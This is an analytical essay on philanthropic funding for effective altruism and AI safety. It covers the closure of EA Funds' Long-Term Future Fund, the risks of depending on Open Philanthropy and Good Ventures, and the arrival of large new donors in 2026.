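The Infrastructure Fund's recommended grants fell from about $940,000 a month in 2022 to about $400,000 a month in early 2023. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) reports that the fund granted $1.39 million to 41 projects over the next nine and a half months it covers, or about $146,000 a month. In August 2023, Parikh had thought the fund could use $800,000 a month. A higher bar and a shortage of managers may explain part of the fall, so the separation was not necessarily the main cause.

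One reader wondered whether the match was really a large exit grant, like the one Open Philanthropy gave its criminal justice programme when the programme became a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy had promised nothing after the six months, but it continued to fund EA Funds. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) records another $602,000, mostly for salaries. EA Funds later merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism and, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, expected Open Philanthropy to keep supporting its operations through the Centre. The managers had become more independent in choosing grants, but Open Philanthropy still helped pay the staff who processed them.

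EA Funds also tried to make its choices more distinctive. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang proposed that the Infrastructure Fund concentrate on effective altruism as a general approach to doing good, instead of on particular causes. In the discussion of the fund's March 2024 report, a commenter guessed that the share of money going to principles-first work would fall anyway, because Open Philanthropy had much more to give. A small fund can sustain a few neglected projects, but it cannot change the balance of a field that a much larger funder is moving in another direction.

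### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund was growing before it separated from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants. Its managers mostly worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and Bergal thought the fund was badly set up to handle so many applications. The median response time was 29 days, but the mean was 54 because some applicants waited far longer.

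The collapse of FTX made this worse. More people applied, and each decision mattered more because applicants had fewer alternatives. At least one manager was also overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Bergal thought the fund had become significantly less reliable in roughly the eight months after the collapse, when stranded grantees most needed other funders.

In August 2026 Parikh announced that the fund would close. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Open Philanthropy expected to spend about that much on AI safety every two weeks in 2026.

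Parikh gave reasons other than a lack of donations. Other funders had started making large numbers of grants for technical research, policy and career changes, and the managers thought they could do more good working elsewhere. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because they went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. Parikh had begun to avoid grants that would cause the Centre trouble, so belonging to the charity limited the fund's choices even after it had become independent of its largest donor.

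About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $1 million, went to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The old managers kept control of the rest, which they planned to distribute mainly through a joint grant round called Lightcone Commons. Unlike the old fund, the new one has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. Lundin argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders do not make grants that small.

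The closure left ordinary donors with fewer tested options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization had relied on two funds to reduce catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and one run by Longview Philanthropy, and that both were closing. The organization approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation in 2026.

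### The case for more donors

More donors make a field harder to bankrupt and can also catch one another's mistakes. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which started in 2023 and draws on several donors, was already funding such work. Separate funders also hear from different people. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

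If each funder independently approves half of the good projects it sees and 5% of the harmful ones, both kinds are more likely to be funded when more funders consider them.

| Number of funders | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

A harmful project can go ahead if just one funder mistakenly backs it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing warnings, but if they share all their opinions, they end up making a single judgment. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that busy managers relied heavily on personal networks and were more likely to lean on Open Philanthropy's view of ambitious new organisations. There are therefore fewer independent opinions than funders.

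Some organisations also cannot grow on one donor's money alone. A think tank that works with conservatives may need conservative funders, and a European think tank may need European ones. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its best grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. If an organisation caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at c, Good Ventures can give at most c/(1 − c) dollars for each dollar from others. That is one dollar if the cap is one half, and 50 cents if it is one third.

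Partly for these reasons, Coefficient Giving believes it can usually offer outside donors AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. It was recruiting donors when it published this estimate, so it had a reason to favor a high figure. But in publishing it, Coefficient Giving also admitted that Good Ventures was passing over some of the best opportunities.

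The freedom to criticise is harder to measure, because nobody can count the people who said nothing. An organisation that gets 80% of its money from one funder takes a risk by attacking that funder in public, even if the funder would not mind. The dependence did not silence everyone, since many people, including some grantees, criticised Open Philanthropy on the forum.

### Limits of that case

Very few people can give tens of millions of dollars a year, and fewer want to spend it on reducing catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy could not have created new donors by giving less, and its grantees would have depended on it less only because they had less money.

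Open Philanthropy may have been able to do more to attract donors. Habryka wrote in 2024 that it had discouraged and declined to fund his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to make it easier for new donors to give. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for this work, since a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would not be truly independent. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs.

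Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared, it had felt as though "plurality was happening". Having two large donors looked much safer than having one, but the second brought its own dangers. Moskovitz also found that a second foundation had not protected his reputation, because outsiders treated him as a follower of Bankman-Fried.

Having many small funders also takes up time for both funders and applicants. Parikh expected EA Funds to spend a much larger share of its time on fundraising after the separation, and to struggle to replace its two chairs. If each proposal takes 20 hours, a founder who has to combine five small grants may spend 100 hours on applications before starting work. The number of funders can also grow without adding much money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five new grantmaking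 bodies since the start of 2023, yet Open Philanthropy still supplied most of the AI safety money in 2025.

A large funder is also useful in a crisis. Small emergency schemes could support a few people, but only an organisation with billions of dollars and existing staff could replace a research group's budget within weeks. With twenty medium-sized donors, the field would have been less likely to lose 40% of its money at once, but after a general market fall each donor might have waited for the others to step in.

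### The donors' part in decisions

In March 2024 Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz, Tuna in particular, had recently wanted to engage more, and that the couple would now have input on some decisions staff had been making on their own. He saw this as a return to Open Philanthropy's early days, when staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. He did not connect the change with FTX. He expected the couple to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree, and he wanted a wider range of funders to enter AI safety.

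Later in 2024, Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, because its leaders had too little time and attention for so many causes. By October 2025, Good Ventures had become open to some work it had ruled out, including research on whether AI systems could have moral standing.

These events show why a capable staff does not fully protect grantees from the risks of relying on one donor. An applicant had to persuade Open Philanthropy that a project was worth funding, and the donors also had to be willing to put their names to it. Berger called reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

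Someone suggested that Good Ventures give an independent organisation a large endowment and no instructions. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. People in the city blamed him, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for the man. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would have made funding more diverse.

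Habryka had the better argument about the field's interests, because an endowment would have protected grantees if the donors changed their minds, which consultation cannot do. But the couple would have given up control of their own money while keeping much of the blame, and nobody had a strong claim to demand that. Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, but he thought his power came from the lack of other funders, so his departure would have changed little until some appeared.

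### Large new donors in 2026

By 2026 large new funders had appeared. According to the bulletin, Longview Philanthropy's AI safety grants were expected to grow from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, were expected to grow from nothing to $250 million, and those from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, from $30 million to $100 million.

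Funders other than Open Philanthropy are expected to increase their combined funding from about $154 million to $780 million. If they do, the field could lose Open Philanthropy entirely and still have more money than it had from all funders in 2025. That would have been impossible in 2023. The loss would still be a severe shock to organisations that had hired staff on the assumption that Open Philanthropy's funding would continue.

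*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Many expected donors work at AI companies. In December 2025, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compared the prospect of donations from Anthropic's staff with the months before FTX failed, when the community was just starting to consider how sudden wealth was changing it.

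FTX's collapse is a useful warning, though Anthropic and OpenAI are very different businesses. If much of the new money comes from shares in a few AI companies, a fall in their value would hit many donors at once. Some donors will also own part of the companies whose risks their grantees study. Money from outside the AI industry would help more than the same amount from another AI shareholder.

Judgement about what to fund remains more concentrated than the funding itself. Open Philanthropy has 70 of the roughly 109 full-time staff in the bulletin, or 64%, compared with 56% of the expected grants. It also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Berger explained in 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching its intended level of spending, which was part of a major change of direction for Open Philanthropy. In September 2026 Open Philanthropy announced a new head of philanthropic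 advice, Joe Huston, to manage its multi-donor funds and expand its work for major philanthropists. If the new donors mostly follow its recommendations, the field will be much less likely to run out of money, but a project that Open Philanthropy dislikes may still struggle to get funding.

In Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. That is at most 2.5% of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, but it allows some of Moskovitz's money to reach projects that Open Philanthropy's staff did not choose.
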